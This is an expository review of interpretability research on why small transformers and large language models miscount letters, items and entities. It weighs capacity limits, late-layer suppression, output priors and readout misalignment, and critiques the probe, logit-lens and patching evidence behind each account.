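*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) examined how a network can trade one kind of capacity for another. Its one-layer transformers had to replace each symbol in a sequence with the number of times it appeared, turning [A, B, D, D, B, B] into [1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3]. The main tests used sequences of 10 symbols drawn from a set of 32.

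In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens, and the MLP block needs only one hidden unit. In inventory-based counting, attention mixes the tokens, and the MLP block needs a separate unit to recognize each symbol, 32 in this case. Small design choices determine which method is possible. The weights of a standard attention head always add up to 1, so a signal that every token carries has the same strength after averaging, however many copies there are. Adding a start token solves this. If a head attends equally to the start token and to *c* copies of a symbol, the start token receives a weight of 1/(*c* + 1), so the network can work out the count from that weight and use relation-based counting.

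The networks also coped with fewer dimensions than symbols. Counts are whole numbers, so a small error from overlapping vectors disappears in rounding, and sharply focused attention reduces the overlap further. For *T* symbols, Behrens and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist with

d = ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ + 2

dimensions, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the 26 letters of the alphabet this gives 7. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and longer sequences require sharper attention, so the formula may not hold for long lists on real hardware. Still, it shows that the threshold at *d* = *m* belongs to the histogram method and is not a general limit on counting.

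### Long runs of identical items

Lists of identical items contain only one symbol to count, so crowding between symbols matters little, but the averaging in attention causes a different problem. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a sequence with a copy that repeats its last token once more. They prove that the two sequences' final vectors at the last position become arbitrarily similar as the sequence grows, which they call representational collapse.

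Suppose an attention head attends equally to one start token and *n* identical items, so that the items together receive a weight of *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from 2 items to 3 raises this weight from 0.667 to 0.750, but going from 50 to 51 raises it only from 0.9804 to 0.9808. Language models often store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so the last two weights round to the same number. The count at which this happens depends on how a model encodes the count. The start token's weight, for example, would still differ between 50 and 51 items after rounding, because the format is finer near zero.

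Barbero and colleagues apply this reasoning layer by layer in their proof, since nearly identical outputs from one layer become nearly identical inputs to the next. Once rounding makes the two vectors equal, the model must miscount at least one of the sequences. The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance, so a different way of encoding position could keep the vectors distinct.

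In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the difference between the vectors approached the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits, but it shrank more slowly when the digits varied. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. Barbero and colleagues also found that Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model, answered 100 far more often than any other number when counting long sequences. They suspect that the model was estimating instead of counting. The preference for 100 could equally reflect an output prior, so we can't conclude from the answers alone that the model had lost the count.

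### Counting beyond the training range

In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) tested whether a transformer that has learned to count to 50 can continue to 100. They trained networks with one, two or four layers and 1,024-dimensional vectors to output a running count at every token. Each count was a single token, so the networks didn't have to spell numbers or write them digit by digit.

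In the basic version, networks with three of the five methods of handling position had 100% accuracy up to 50 and 0% beyond. With the other two methods, the network could not tell identical items apart, and accuracy was 2% even within the training range. But the basic test was too harsh, because the networks had never had to output a number above 50 in training. Adding the number sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on to the training data did not help. Chang and Bisk therefore let the count start from a given number. A sequence that starts at 60 and contains 20 items teaches the network to output numbers up to 80 without showing it more than 50 items.

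With this change, every network reached 100% accuracy within the training range, even those with one layer. Beyond that range, a four-layer network with rotary position encoding, a common method in language models, reached 98.9%, while the other four-layer networks scored between 46% and 84%. Even the network that reached 98.9% failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences. Chang and Bisk report the best of five training runs, so a typical run did worse. Traditional recurrent networks with a single layer counted almost perfectly beyond the training range.

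All of these networks had the capacity to count to 50, so their failures concern what networks learn. Theorists study the same problem with C-RASP, a small programming language meant to describe what transformers can compute. One of its basic operations counts the earlier positions that meet a condition. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that transformers will extend a task to longer inputs if a C-RASP program can express it. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that this guarantee depends on an idealized form of learning. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that tasks within TC⁰ differ greatly in whether networks extend them to longer inputs, and that C-RASP separates tasks that TC⁰ does not.

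*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know, but notes that no general procedure can compute how long the training examples have to be. Chang and Bisk object to treating counting as a basic operation. Part of this disagreement may come from differences in the tasks. C-RASP studies usually ask whether a sequence belongs to a set, such as sequences with more a's than b's, so longer inputs don't require new answers. Chang and Bisk require the network to name a count it has never seen.

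### Two meanings of interference

Yehudai and colleagues use "interference" to mean the overlap between vectors that share too few dimensions, which is a limit on capacity. Datta and colleagues use it to mean a learned behavior, in which later parts of a network override a correct count.

The three-letter example shows the difference between a missing representation and internal interference. For a word with two A's, one B and one C, a model that sums vectors in a plane gets the same result as for a single A. Weakening a later component cannot recover the second A because the sum has already lost it. A model with three dimensions can represent both A's correctly but still answer 1 if a late MLP block raises the score of "1". Weakening that block could help, but adding dimensions would not.

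Real crowding would rarely be this complete. It would more often make neighboring counts hard to tell apart, so errors should become more frequent as counts rise and should usually be small. Crowding is therefore a more plausible problem for high counts, even in large models. An override towards "1" would instead produce the same wrong answer for words with two or three matching letters.

### Counts of one to three in a short word

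None of these limits comes close to ruling out the counts in "apple". The 26 letters fit on separate axes in a vector of 4,096 numbers, so even the histogram method works. Lists of words draw on a larger vocabulary, about 152,000 tokens in Qwen3-8B. If the token vectors were spread as evenly as the Welch bound permits, the largest overlap would be about 0.015, and four other items would shift a count by at most about 0.06, which rounding removes. The overlaps in a trained model may be larger, but rounding still gives the right count as long as the total shift stays below 0.5.

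The general theorem of Yehudai and colleagues does not predict errors at this scale either. With Qwen3-8B's dimensions and vocabulary, *m*^(1/*d*) is about 1.003. Even if the vector length and the network's total magnification were both only 1, the theorem would predict an error only for sequences longer than about 690 tokens, and greater magnification would raise that threshold. The alternative method, which converts 1/*c* into *c*, uses four hidden units for each possible count, so counts of 1 to 3 need 12 units.

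Zhang and colleagues concede that models as large as GPT-4 should have enough layers to count to 10 internally. Chang and Bisk's one-layer networks are more direct evidence, because they learned to count to 50 through ordinary training.

Language models may still have a practical limit on counting, because they have to do more than these small networks. They must extract letters from tokens before counting them, and their vectors also hold much other information. Hiraoka and Inui found that in spelling, a word's later letters become available only in higher layers. If the same happens during counting, only the layers after that point can find the matches, add them up and move the total to the answer position. A model with enough layers to count the visible items in a short list could then have too few to count letters.

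## The case that later layers suppress the correct count

Models with billions of parameters have ample capacity to represent the counts 1, 2 and 3, yet they often get these counts wrong. According to the late-suppression view, the network computes the right number, but components in its last layers then give another answer a higher score. Datta and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view in an April 2026 preprint.

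### Accuracy no better than guessing

Datta and colleagues tested twelve open models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) and Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion). Base models are trained only to continue text, and instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests. The 10,000 test prompts were divided equally among the answers 1, 2 and 3. Base models completed sentences such as "The p count for apple equals", while instruction-tuned models received a question and the opening words of a reply, such as "The number is". Both had to give the count as the next token, without any intermediate steps.

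The base models scored close to 33%, the accuracy expected from guessing among three equally common answers. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" nearly every time, whereas the Llama models spread their answers about evenly over the three counts. Both patterns give about the same accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

The instruction-tuned models scored about 40%, and most of them alternated between "1" and "2". The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept answering "1" and scored slightly higher than the others. The test was balanced over three counts, so a model that always answers "1" would score exactly one third. Datta and colleagues' explanation for the Qwen model's advantage, that most letters occur only once in a word, therefore cannot be right.

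The tendency to answer "1" may also explain some apparent differences in difficulty. Qwen and Gemma did worse on letters at the start or end of a word than on letters in the middle, and worse on vowels than on consonants. A letter that appears at both ends of a word occurs at least twice, so a model that always answers "1" gets every such case wrong. Vowels also tend to repeat more than consonants. The Llama models, which did not favor "1", stayed near chance in all these groups.

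### Reading the count at three positions

Datta and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each letter and layer to test whether the models represented the count. They used 1,000 words for each count that was common enough, plus 1,000 words without the letter. No word or token from the training data appeared in the test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing words.

In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on individual tokens were more than 90% accurate in the early layers. At the last token of a word, where the model has to combine the counts from all the word's tokens, accuracy was still above 80%. At the answer position it stayed below 80% in every layer.

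The accuracy expected from guessing varies by letter. It is 25% for a letter with examples of 0, 1, 2 and 3 occurrences, but 50% for a rare letter that may have enough examples only for 0 and 1. These differences do not appear to explain the high averages, since probes for most letters were highly accurate by the middle layers.

Datta and colleagues also report that the correct count remains readable when the model answers incorrectly. A rough calculation supports this. The model is wrong on about 67% of the balanced prompts. If a probe is right on 80% of the same prompts, then the probe is right and the model wrong on at least 80 + 67 − 100 = 47% of them, which is at least 70% of the model's errors. The calculation is rough because the probes were also tested on words without the letter.

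The probe's lower accuracy at the answer position suggests a partial routing failure, and Datta and colleagues accept that some information is lost between the word and the end of the prompt. But a probe with 70% accuracy at the answer position would still be right about twice as often as the model. Lost information therefore cannot explain all the errors if the model can use the same signal as the probe, though whether the model can do so is a separate question.

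### The gap between the model's answer and the correct one

The evidence for suppression comes mainly from the logit lens. Datta and colleagues applied it before and after each part of the last layers, and each time calculated the probability gap, P(model's final answer) − P(correct answer).

If the gap widens across an MLP block or a set of attention heads, they count the change as suppression by that component. They averaged the results over about 100 prompts that the model answered incorrectly. In percentage points, the gap widened as follows:

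| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block in the second-to-last layer | about 4 | negligible |
| Attention heads in the last layer | about 9 | about 0.2 |
| MLP block in the last layer | about 8 | about 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that a few late components override a correct count. In Qwen these components push the answer toward "1", and in Llama they push it toward a near-random choice.

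Selecting prompts that the model answers incorrectly guarantees part of this result. On these prompts, the model's final probability for the wrong answer is higher than for the correct one, so the final gap must be positive. In early layers, the logit lens often gives both digits a probability near zero, so the gap is near zero too. It must then widen between those layers and the output, even in a model that has no information about letters. Datta and colleagues note that their results vary widely between prompts but remain mostly positive, which they take as a sign that suppression dominates, but the final gap would be positive on these prompts with or without suppression.

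Examining only wrong answers can also make random variation look like suppression. Suppose that the correct answer is "2" and that, before the last MLP block, "1" and "2" each have a probability of 50%. On half of the prompts the block moves 3.5 percentage points of probability from "2" to "1", and on the other half it moves 3.5 points from "1" to "2". The model then answers the first half wrongly, with "1" ahead by 53.5 − 46.5 = 7 points. Examining only those prompts would suggest that the block suppresses the correct answer by 7 points, although its average effect over all prompts is zero. This could explain the result for Llama-3.2-3B, which has near-uniform answers and an average effect of 7.5 points.

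Random variation doesn't explain Qwen2.5-3B's behavior, because the model consistently favors "1". But its late components may raise "1" on every prompt, which would help on the one-third of prompts where "1" is correct. These components would then be promoting a common answer rather than detecting the correct count and opposing it.

The gap also cannot show whether the correct answer lost probability. In these invented examples the correct answer is "2":

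| What the last layer does | "1" before | "2" before | "1" after | "2" after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves probability from other tokens to both digits in equal proportion | 6% | 4% | 60% | 40% | 2 points | 20 points |
| Raises both digits, but "1" more | 30% | 20% | 60% | 30% | 10 points | 30 points |
| Lowers "2" and raises "1" | 30% | 40% | 50% | 20% | −10 points | 30 points |

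The gap widens in all three cases, but the correct answer loses probability only in the third. In the first, "2" rises from 4% to 40%, and the ratio between the two digits stays at 3 to 2. The last layer has only made it more likely that the answer is a digit. Late suppression predicts the third case, which differs from the others because the gap starts out negative, with the correct digit ahead. Datta and colleagues describe how much the gap grows in late layers, but they do not identify a layer at which the correct digit led.

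Two of their figures suggest that the correct answer may have gained probability. They report that Qwen's last layer raises the probability of the habitual answer by about 30 percentage points. In the table, the changes for that layer's attention heads and MLP block add up to 17 points. If those 17 points measure how much the gap between the habitual and correct answers grew on the same prompts, the correct answer must have gained about 13 points, since 30 − 13 = 17. This isn't proof, because the two figures may come from different calculations. Separate curves for each digit, drawn for both right and wrong answers, would show whether the correct answer gained probability.

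### Patching on prompts that the model already favors

Activation patching could provide stronger evidence because it changes the network's computation. Datta and colleagues created corrupted prompts by altering the word, the letter or both. For example, they paired the clean prompt "The number of a's in apple is" (correct answer 1) with the corrupted prompt "The number of a's in ada is" (correct answer 2).

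One attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, reportedly in the last layer, had a restoration score of about −10% to −15%. The negative score is consistent with the head working against the correct count.

But Datta and colleagues patched only pairs in which the model favored the correct answer on the clean prompt, with a logit difference above zero and at least 0.5 higher than on the corrupted prompt. The filter was sound, because the restoration score divides by the difference between the two runs and becomes unstable when that difference is small. However, it means that the patching results cover prompts on which the model favored the correct answer, while the logit lens results cover wrong answers. A head can oppose the correct answer on the patching prompts without causing the errors examined with the logit lens.

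The filter is also a problem when a model nearly always answers "1". Such a model favors the correct answer most clearly when that answer is "1", so many of the clean prompts probably had "1" as the correct answer. On those prompts, a head with a negative score works against "1", so it would counteract the bias that produces the wrong answers.

The method of averaging also gives extra weight to large effects. Datta and colleagues combined restoration scores *s* with the formula

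aggregate = Σ(|s| · s) / Σ|s|

so that many scores near zero would not hide a strong effect. Take nine scores of 0.05 and one of −0.5. Their ordinary average is −0.005, or almost nothing, but the formula gives about −0.24. A clearly negative aggregate can therefore come from one large negative score among many small positive ones.

Datta and colleagues also used patching to trace how the count travels from the word to the answer position. They found no attention head that specialized in carrying it. Restoration was below 5% and spread over many attention layers. They suggest that the information is scattered over many heads and may arrive incomplete. That would be a routing failure, which could cause errors without any suppression.

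Datta and colleagues did not try ablation, the most direct test of suppression. They describe their work as identifying failures rather than fixing them. In a later ablation study of repeated words, Venkatesh found that removing one component changed the model's wrong answer but did not restore the correct one.

### Negative circuits and competitive decoding

Datta and colleagues call the late MLP blocks and attention heads that widen the gap "negative components". Together, these components form a "negative circuit", which the paper defines as a subnetwork that lowers correct signals in favor of more probable but incorrect outputs.

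Earlier research set a stricter standard for the word "circuit". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that names Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper identified a circuit of 26 attention heads and tested it by replacing the heads outside it with average values. The circuit had to perform the task about as well as the full model and contain all the relevant heads and no irrelevant ones. It failed the hardest of these tests, but Wang and colleagues could at least measure how much of the behavior it explained. The negative circuit for counting is a list of components that widen the gap, and nobody has tested it in the same way.

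In their abstract, Datta and colleagues also present the results as evidence of "competitive decoding", meaning that correct and incorrect answers coexist during a run, the layers keep changing their relative weight, and suppression affects the final output as much as amplification does. In a weak sense this must be true of any language model, because probabilities add up to 1 and anything that raises one answer's probability lowers the others. The paper's only evidence for the stronger claim, that some components specifically suppress the correct answer, is the logit-lens and patching results.

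### Negative heads in GPT-2

Some model components lower the score of a correct answer. Wang and colleagues found that three heads in GPT-2 small, which they call name movers, copy the correct answer, "Mary", to the output. They measured each head's direct effect on the answer by replacing only that effect with the head's effect in a sentence with unrelated names. The model favored "Mary" less when they did this to the name movers, but more when they did it to two other late heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer). These two heads attend to the same name but lower its score, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads.

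The model nevertheless gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. A network can therefore contain negative heads and still almost always succeed, so finding them in a network that fails does not show that they cause the failure.

Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads hedge against costly mistakes. During training, a model pays a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that it gave to the correct token. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's favorite is right 90% of the time. If it gives the favorite a probability of 99.9%, its average penalty is

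0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 6.91 ≈ 0.69

If it gives the favorite only 90%, the average penalty falls to

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.32

Training therefore rewards a component that reduces excessive confidence. The reduction still leaves the more likely answer ranked first, because a model that ranked the other answer higher would be wrong 90% of the time.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later explained most of what head 10.7 does. After "All's fair in love and", early layers tend to predict "love" again, because words in a text often recur. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which helps make "war" the top prediction. The paper calls this process copy suppression. When the researchers removed everything else the head does, copy suppression still accounted for 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text. The head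 lowers the score of the correct name in the Mary sentence because "Mary" is also a copied word.

In ordinary text, copy suppression improves the model's predictions on average. McDougall and colleagues also found that head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident. They note that the suppression is too weak to change the model's top prediction on the Mary sentences.

 

Copy suppression is an unlikely cause of letter-counting errors. It acts only on a token that already appears in the text, and "The number of p's in apple is" contains no "2" for a head to attend to. The component most suspected of suppressing the count in Llama-3.2-3B is also an MLP block, which cannot attend to earlier positions. The GPT-2 studies make late suppression more plausible in general, but they do not show how it would happen in counting.

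When head 10.7 stops suppressing a word, the word keeps its high score, and head 11.10 often suppresses it instead. This complicates the search for a suppressor in a counting model, because an experimenter who removes only one might see little change if another takes over.

### A preference for common answers

The habit of answering "1" has a simpler possible source in the way language models learn. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that training on next-word prediction biases models towards common outputs, even in tasks with one exact answer. They use Bayes' rule, which for counting gives

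P(count | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | count) · P(count)

The first factor on the right measures how well the prompt fits each count. The second is the output prior, or how common the count is in general. The prior affects the answer when the model is uncertain, but it would not matter if the model read the prompt perfectly, because only one count would fit. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behavior should resemble this calculation, not that models carry it out.

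Suppose the word is "apple" and the model's evidence favors "2" over "1" by 3 to 1, while the prior favors "1" by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 5 to 3 for "1", and the model answers incorrectly. If the evidence favored "2" by 20 to 1, the same prior would leave odds of 4 to 1 for "2", and the model would answer correctly.

McCoy and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now superseded. The models had to count the letters or words in lists of 1 to 100 items, with 30 lists for each length. Larger numbers are usually rarer in text, so a decline in accuracy with length could reflect either size or rarity. Accuracy correlated more strongly with a number's frequency than with its size (rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 versus 0.57 to 0.81).

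McCoy and colleagues separated the two factors in a second test, using numbers that appear in text at least twice as often as one or more nearby numbers.

The neighbors were the two numbers below and the two above, such as 28, 29, 31 and 32 for 30. The common numbers and their neighbors had the same average size, but the models were much more accurate when the right answer was a common number. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered "30" for a string of 29. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, was still sensitive to the probability of the output.

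An output prior and late suppression can look identical inside a network. Odds of 5 to 1 correspond to a difference of ln 5 ≈ 1.6 between two logits, so a late MLP block that raises the score of "1" by 1.6 on every prompt would implement the prior from the "apple" example. On a prompt with the answer 2, the logit lens would show "1" gaining on "2" at that block, but the answer would still be correct if the evidence for "2" were strong. Late suppression requires the correct count to have a clear lead before the late layers act, whereas an output prior can produce the error when that lead is small.

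Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, provide evidence that late MLP blocks do favor small digits. Benford's law describes how often each digit *d* comes first in numbers from many natural sources:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This gives about 30% for 1, 18% for 2 and 12% for 3. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a large collection of training text. They then tested six open models on seven kinds of numerical problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. The models produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's wrong answers, the first incorrect digit was even more likely to be small.

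Shao and colleagues applied the logit lens to prompts where the model was uncertain and saw the preference for small digits emerge mainly in the last layers. When "1" and a larger digit reached equal probability, "1" then gained probability faster. They traced the preference to a small set of neurons in late MLP blocks. Removing those neurons reduced the models' overproduction of small digits and corrected some of their errors. Datta and colleagues did not try such an intervention.

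The result supports the late-suppression view's claim about location, since the bias arises late and in MLP blocks. It also suggests that the mechanism works by promoting a common digit. The result comes from calculation problems, though, so letter counting may differ. Benford's law favors "1" over "2" by only about 1.7 to 1, which is too weak to explain why Qwen answers "1" nearly every time, because even modest evidence for "2" would outweigh it. Either the prior toward "1" is much stronger for letter counts, which Datta and colleagues suspect because most letters in a word occur only once, or very little information about the count reaches the digit scores.

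### The comparison of model sizes

Datta and colleagues found that larger models did not count better than smaller ones, which suggests that capacity is not the problem. The larger models also scored close to chance, had the same answer biases and produced similar logit-lens curves, with the gap widening in the last two layers. Instruction tuning changed which answers most models preferred, but the gap still widened in the late layers.

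Datta and colleagues describe the larger models as about four times the size of the smaller ones. This is roughly true for Gemma, whose models have 2 and 9 billion parameters, but the larger Qwen model is only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, and the larger Llama model only 2.7 times. The two Llama models also come from different releases. The comparison is good evidence that a moderate increase in size does not remove the errors when a model must answer immediately. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show what happens in models many times larger.

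They add that even GPT-4 struggles to count letters unless it can write out its reasoning or use tools, and they argue from this that scale alone does not solve the problem. But the capacity view also predicts that models will need written steps. The probes provide stronger evidence against insufficient capacity, because they recover the count even in the small models.

### Overridden or never expressed

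The abstract posted online with the preprint says the failures are "not due to" missing representations or insufficient scale. The paper's own wording, "not primarily due to", fits the evidence better. Probe accuracy drops between the word and the answer position, so some information may be missing, and the size comparison stops at 9 billion parameters.

Datta and colleagues also give two accounts of what happens to the count at the answer position. In one, late components override a correct signal. In the other, the residual stream contains the count, but the network never converts it into the digit probabilities. Under the second account, which resembles readout misalignment, the digit "2" would have no lead for the last layers to remove, and even a weak preference for "1" would produce the wrong answer.

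## The case that the output layer cannot read the count

A model can answer incorrectly without any late suppression if the digit rows of the unembedding barely respond to the direction that holds the count. Garcia makes the most detailed case for this view, called readout misalignment, in a May 2026 preprint. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues reach the same diagnosis for single-digit counts in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*. They trace the count through the network with linear probes and a signal-to-noise measure, and report that it survives to the final layer in a direction at right angles to the digit rows.

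### A count that no digit row responds to

Suppose the final vector is (1, n), where n is the count, and the unembedding rows are (3, 0) for "1", (2, 0) for "2" and (1, 0) for "3". The logit of "1" is then 3 × 1 + 0 × n = 3 for every n, and the other two logits are always 2 and 1. The model answers "1" every time, although a probe that reads the second number always gets the count right. Editing that number from 1 to 3 would not change the model's answer.

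New rows fix the problem. The last two columns of this table use (−0.5, 1) for "1", (−2, 2) for "2" and (−4.5, 3) for "3":

| Count | Final vector | Original logits of "1", "2", "3" | Answer | New logits of "1", "2", "3" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0, −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1.5, 2, 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2.5, 4, 4.5 | 3 |

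In a real model, the zeros would be small numbers. The digit rows in Qwen3-8B have an average length of 1.455. If one more item moves the final vector by 10 units, and the cosine between that movement and a digit's row is 0.5, the digit's logit rises by 10 × 1.455 × 0.5 ≈ 7.3 points. With a cosine of 0.032, the logit rises by less than half a point.

The choice between two digits depends on the difference between their rows, which is often small. Ait Hou and colleagues report a cosine of 0.865 between the rows for "1" and "2". If the two rows are equally long, their difference is √(2 − 2 × 0.865) ≈ 0.52 times as long as either row. A count direction that aligns with what the digit rows have in common would make every digit more likely without favoring the right one.

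### Probes and cosines in Qwen3-8B

Garcia's main task is entity counting. A passage mentions several kinds of things, such as cats and dogs, and the task is to count those of one kind. The answers range from 1 to 9. When restricted to those nine digits, Qwen3-8B picked the right one in 13.7% of cases, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Garcia also tests character counting, list length and single-digit addition, and runs further checks on Pythia-410M, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B.

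A linear regression on the model's vectors predicted the count with an R² above 0.99 from layer 2 onward. Garcia then measured the angle between the regression's direction and the unembedding rows for numbers. The absolute cosine averaged 0.016 and was at most 0.032 in every layer.

Random directions give similar values. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and its average absolute value is about 0.012. The highest measured value is therefore about two standard deviations from zero, which chance could easily produce in at least one of 36 layers.

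Directions in such a large space can still line up when the model uses them. A probe for the model's next output token had a cosine of 0.115 with the unembedding rows. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a probe for the answer had cosines of 0.31 to 0.48 with the rows for A, B, C and D.

Garcia attributes the misalignment to how training shapes the unembedding. Training pulls the row for "3" towards the average final vector that comes before a "3" in text. Most of those threes appear in dates, rankings and numbered lists, so training does little to align the row with a count of three things. To test this, Garcia retrained the digit rows on sums such as 3 + 4 = 7. The cosine stayed near 0.01, and counting accuracy fell from 24.5% to 18.0%. Retraining the rows on counting examples raised the cosine from 0.007 to 0.028 and accuracy to 51.5%.

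### When a small cosine is enough

The retrained rows had a cosine of only 0.028, still in the range Garcia calls near-random, yet accuracy had doubled. A cosine this small therefore doesn't prevent the output layer from reading a count.

Everyday prompts are stronger evidence against relying on the cosine. Garcia wrote 540 counting prompts in the style of recipes, news items, conversations and similar texts. The cosine was 0.015, as low as before, but Qwen3-8B gave the right number 88.7% of the time when it could write up to 15 tokens. A probe did better, at 96.3%, and Garcia concludes that the bottleneck persists. But if the model can be this accurate with such a low cosine, the cosine alone can't explain the 13.7% accuracy on the other prompts.

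The cosine may also compare the wrong directions. A probe's direction is the one that best predicts the count, which can differ from the direction in which the vector moves as the count rises. Suppose the vector is (n, n + noise), where n is the count. A good probe uses only the first number, so its direction is (1, 0). An unembedding row of (0, 1) is at right angles to the probe, but its logit still rises with the count.

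The difference between the average vectors for different counts follows this movement more closely. Garcia measured this alignment in layers 31 to 35 and found a cosine of 0.038, about three times the average for random directions. The cosine is small, but it may not be due to chance.

Cosines from early layers matter little because the unembedding acts only on the final vector, and later layers can change the direction that encodes the count.

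Garcia also reports that the misalignment is worse in the larger Qwen3-14B, where the cosine is 0.006, about half the average for random directions. But about a third of random directions are this close to perpendicular to any one row. The nine digit rows also point in similar directions, so they are not nine independent checks.

### The right digit in intermediate layers

The logit lens is a better way to distinguish readout misalignment from late suppression, because only suppression predicts that the right digit will rank first in the middle layers and then drop in rank in later ones.

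In Qwen3-8B, the correct digit led in an average of 15.5 of the 36 layers on prompts the model answered correctly, but in only 2.4 layers on prompts it got wrong. This result supports misalignment. Ait Hou and colleagues found the opposite pattern in failures on lists of 11, 13 and 15 items in two Qwen 2.5 models and Gemma 2 27B. When they supplied the leading "1" and examined the second digit, the correct digit led under the lens at intermediate depth, and the wrong one led only in late layers. The unembedding in those models can evidently read something about the count, so readout misalignment may explain the errors of some models but not others.

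### Retraining the digit rows

Garcia retrained only the nine digit rows of Qwen3-8B. The results depend heavily on which tokens the model may output:

| Task | Original rows, digits only | Probe, rounded to a whole number | Retrained rows, digits only | Retrained rows, any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity counting | 13.7% | 98.7% | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| Character counting | 49.3% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 57.7% |
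| List length | 57.7% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Addition | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.0% |

For the last column, Garcia trained the rows to score the correct digit above the wrong digits and all other tokens. This hurt performance on addition, because the original model already scored 88.7% when it could output any token.

On entity counting, the original model's accuracy was 0% when any token could count as its answer, because a space, a newline or a punctuation mark always ranked first. The output layer's rows for digits are shorter than average, which lowers the digits' logits. When Garcia doubled the length of these rows without changing their direction, accuracy rose to about 26.5%, almost exactly the model's accuracy on the same prompts with only digits allowed. The 0% therefore does not measure how well the model counts.

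It also raises doubts about which token position the answer should be read from. If a model is about to write a space, its digit scores at that point are not the ones it will use for its answer. In a comparison over 2,000 prompts, the original model was right 16.8% of the time when it had to choose a digit immediately and 25.5% of the time when it could write up to eight tokens. Some of the apparent misalignment may come from reading the digit scores one token too early.

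In free generation, the model with retrained rows scored 0%. Garcia explains that it starts to reason in words instead of giving a digit, and that the repair does not work on the new vector each token produces. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the same comparison the original model wrote a digit within eight tokens on 99.7% of prompts, and the model with retrained rows never did. The retraining must have made digits less likely. Training the rows to rank the digits correctly against each other can have this effect, because lowering all nine scores equally does not change their ranking.

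The new rows also work poorly with other prompt formats. In the chat format, Qwen3-8B answered 91% of counting prompts correctly with its original rows. With rows trained on synthetic prompts, its accuracy fell to 45.6% on familiar kinds of items and 43.0% on new ones. Rows trained on chat prompts did much better in that format, raising first-token accuracy from 20.4% to 99.9% on synthetic prompts and reaching 65.2% on natural-language prompts about new kinds of items. Garcia found that the count directions for natural-language and synthetic prompts have a cosine similarity of only 0.114, so a row that fits one format can miss the count in the other.

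### A retrained row is also a probe

When only the nine digits are allowed, the probability of digit *k* is

P(k) = exp(w_k · h) / [exp(w_1 · h) + … + exp(w_9 · h)]

where *h* is the final vector and *w_k* is the unembedding row for *k*. This is the formula for logistic regression, one of the standard linear probes. An experimenter who trains the nine rows on correct counts is therefore fitting a probe and installing it as the model's output layer.

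Retraining the output rows should fix the error whenever the count is linearly decodable from the final vector, whatever caused the error. It could work even if a late component had raised "1" above the correct digit, as long as the count remained in the vector. It could also work by decoding a count that the model never uses for its answers. Successful retraining is therefore strong evidence against a missing representation, but it does little to distinguish between the other explanations.

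The failures also fit this interpretation. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, probes found almost no trace of the answer before the model started to write, and retraining the rows raised accuracy only from 9.6% to 12.8%. On DROP, a reading test, a probe reached 30%, and retraining the rows raised accuracy from 20% to 28%. On MMLU, retraining lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 55.6%. Garcia takes the GSM8K and MMLU results to mean that the bottleneck is specific to tasks such as counting. The results show that retraining doesn't improve accuracy in general, but a probe would also fail on GSM8K if the problem had nothing to do with the output layer.

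The controls do not resolve this ambiguity. Garcia assigned the trained rows to the wrong digits, which lowered accuracy. Garcia also placed them at random non-digit tokens, which changed nothing, but changes to those rows cannot affect the answer when the model may output only digits. In another test, Garcia added 100 to the logit of whichever digit the probe predicted. Accuracy rose to 98.7%, the probe's own accuracy, because such a large bonus forces the model to output the probe's prediction.

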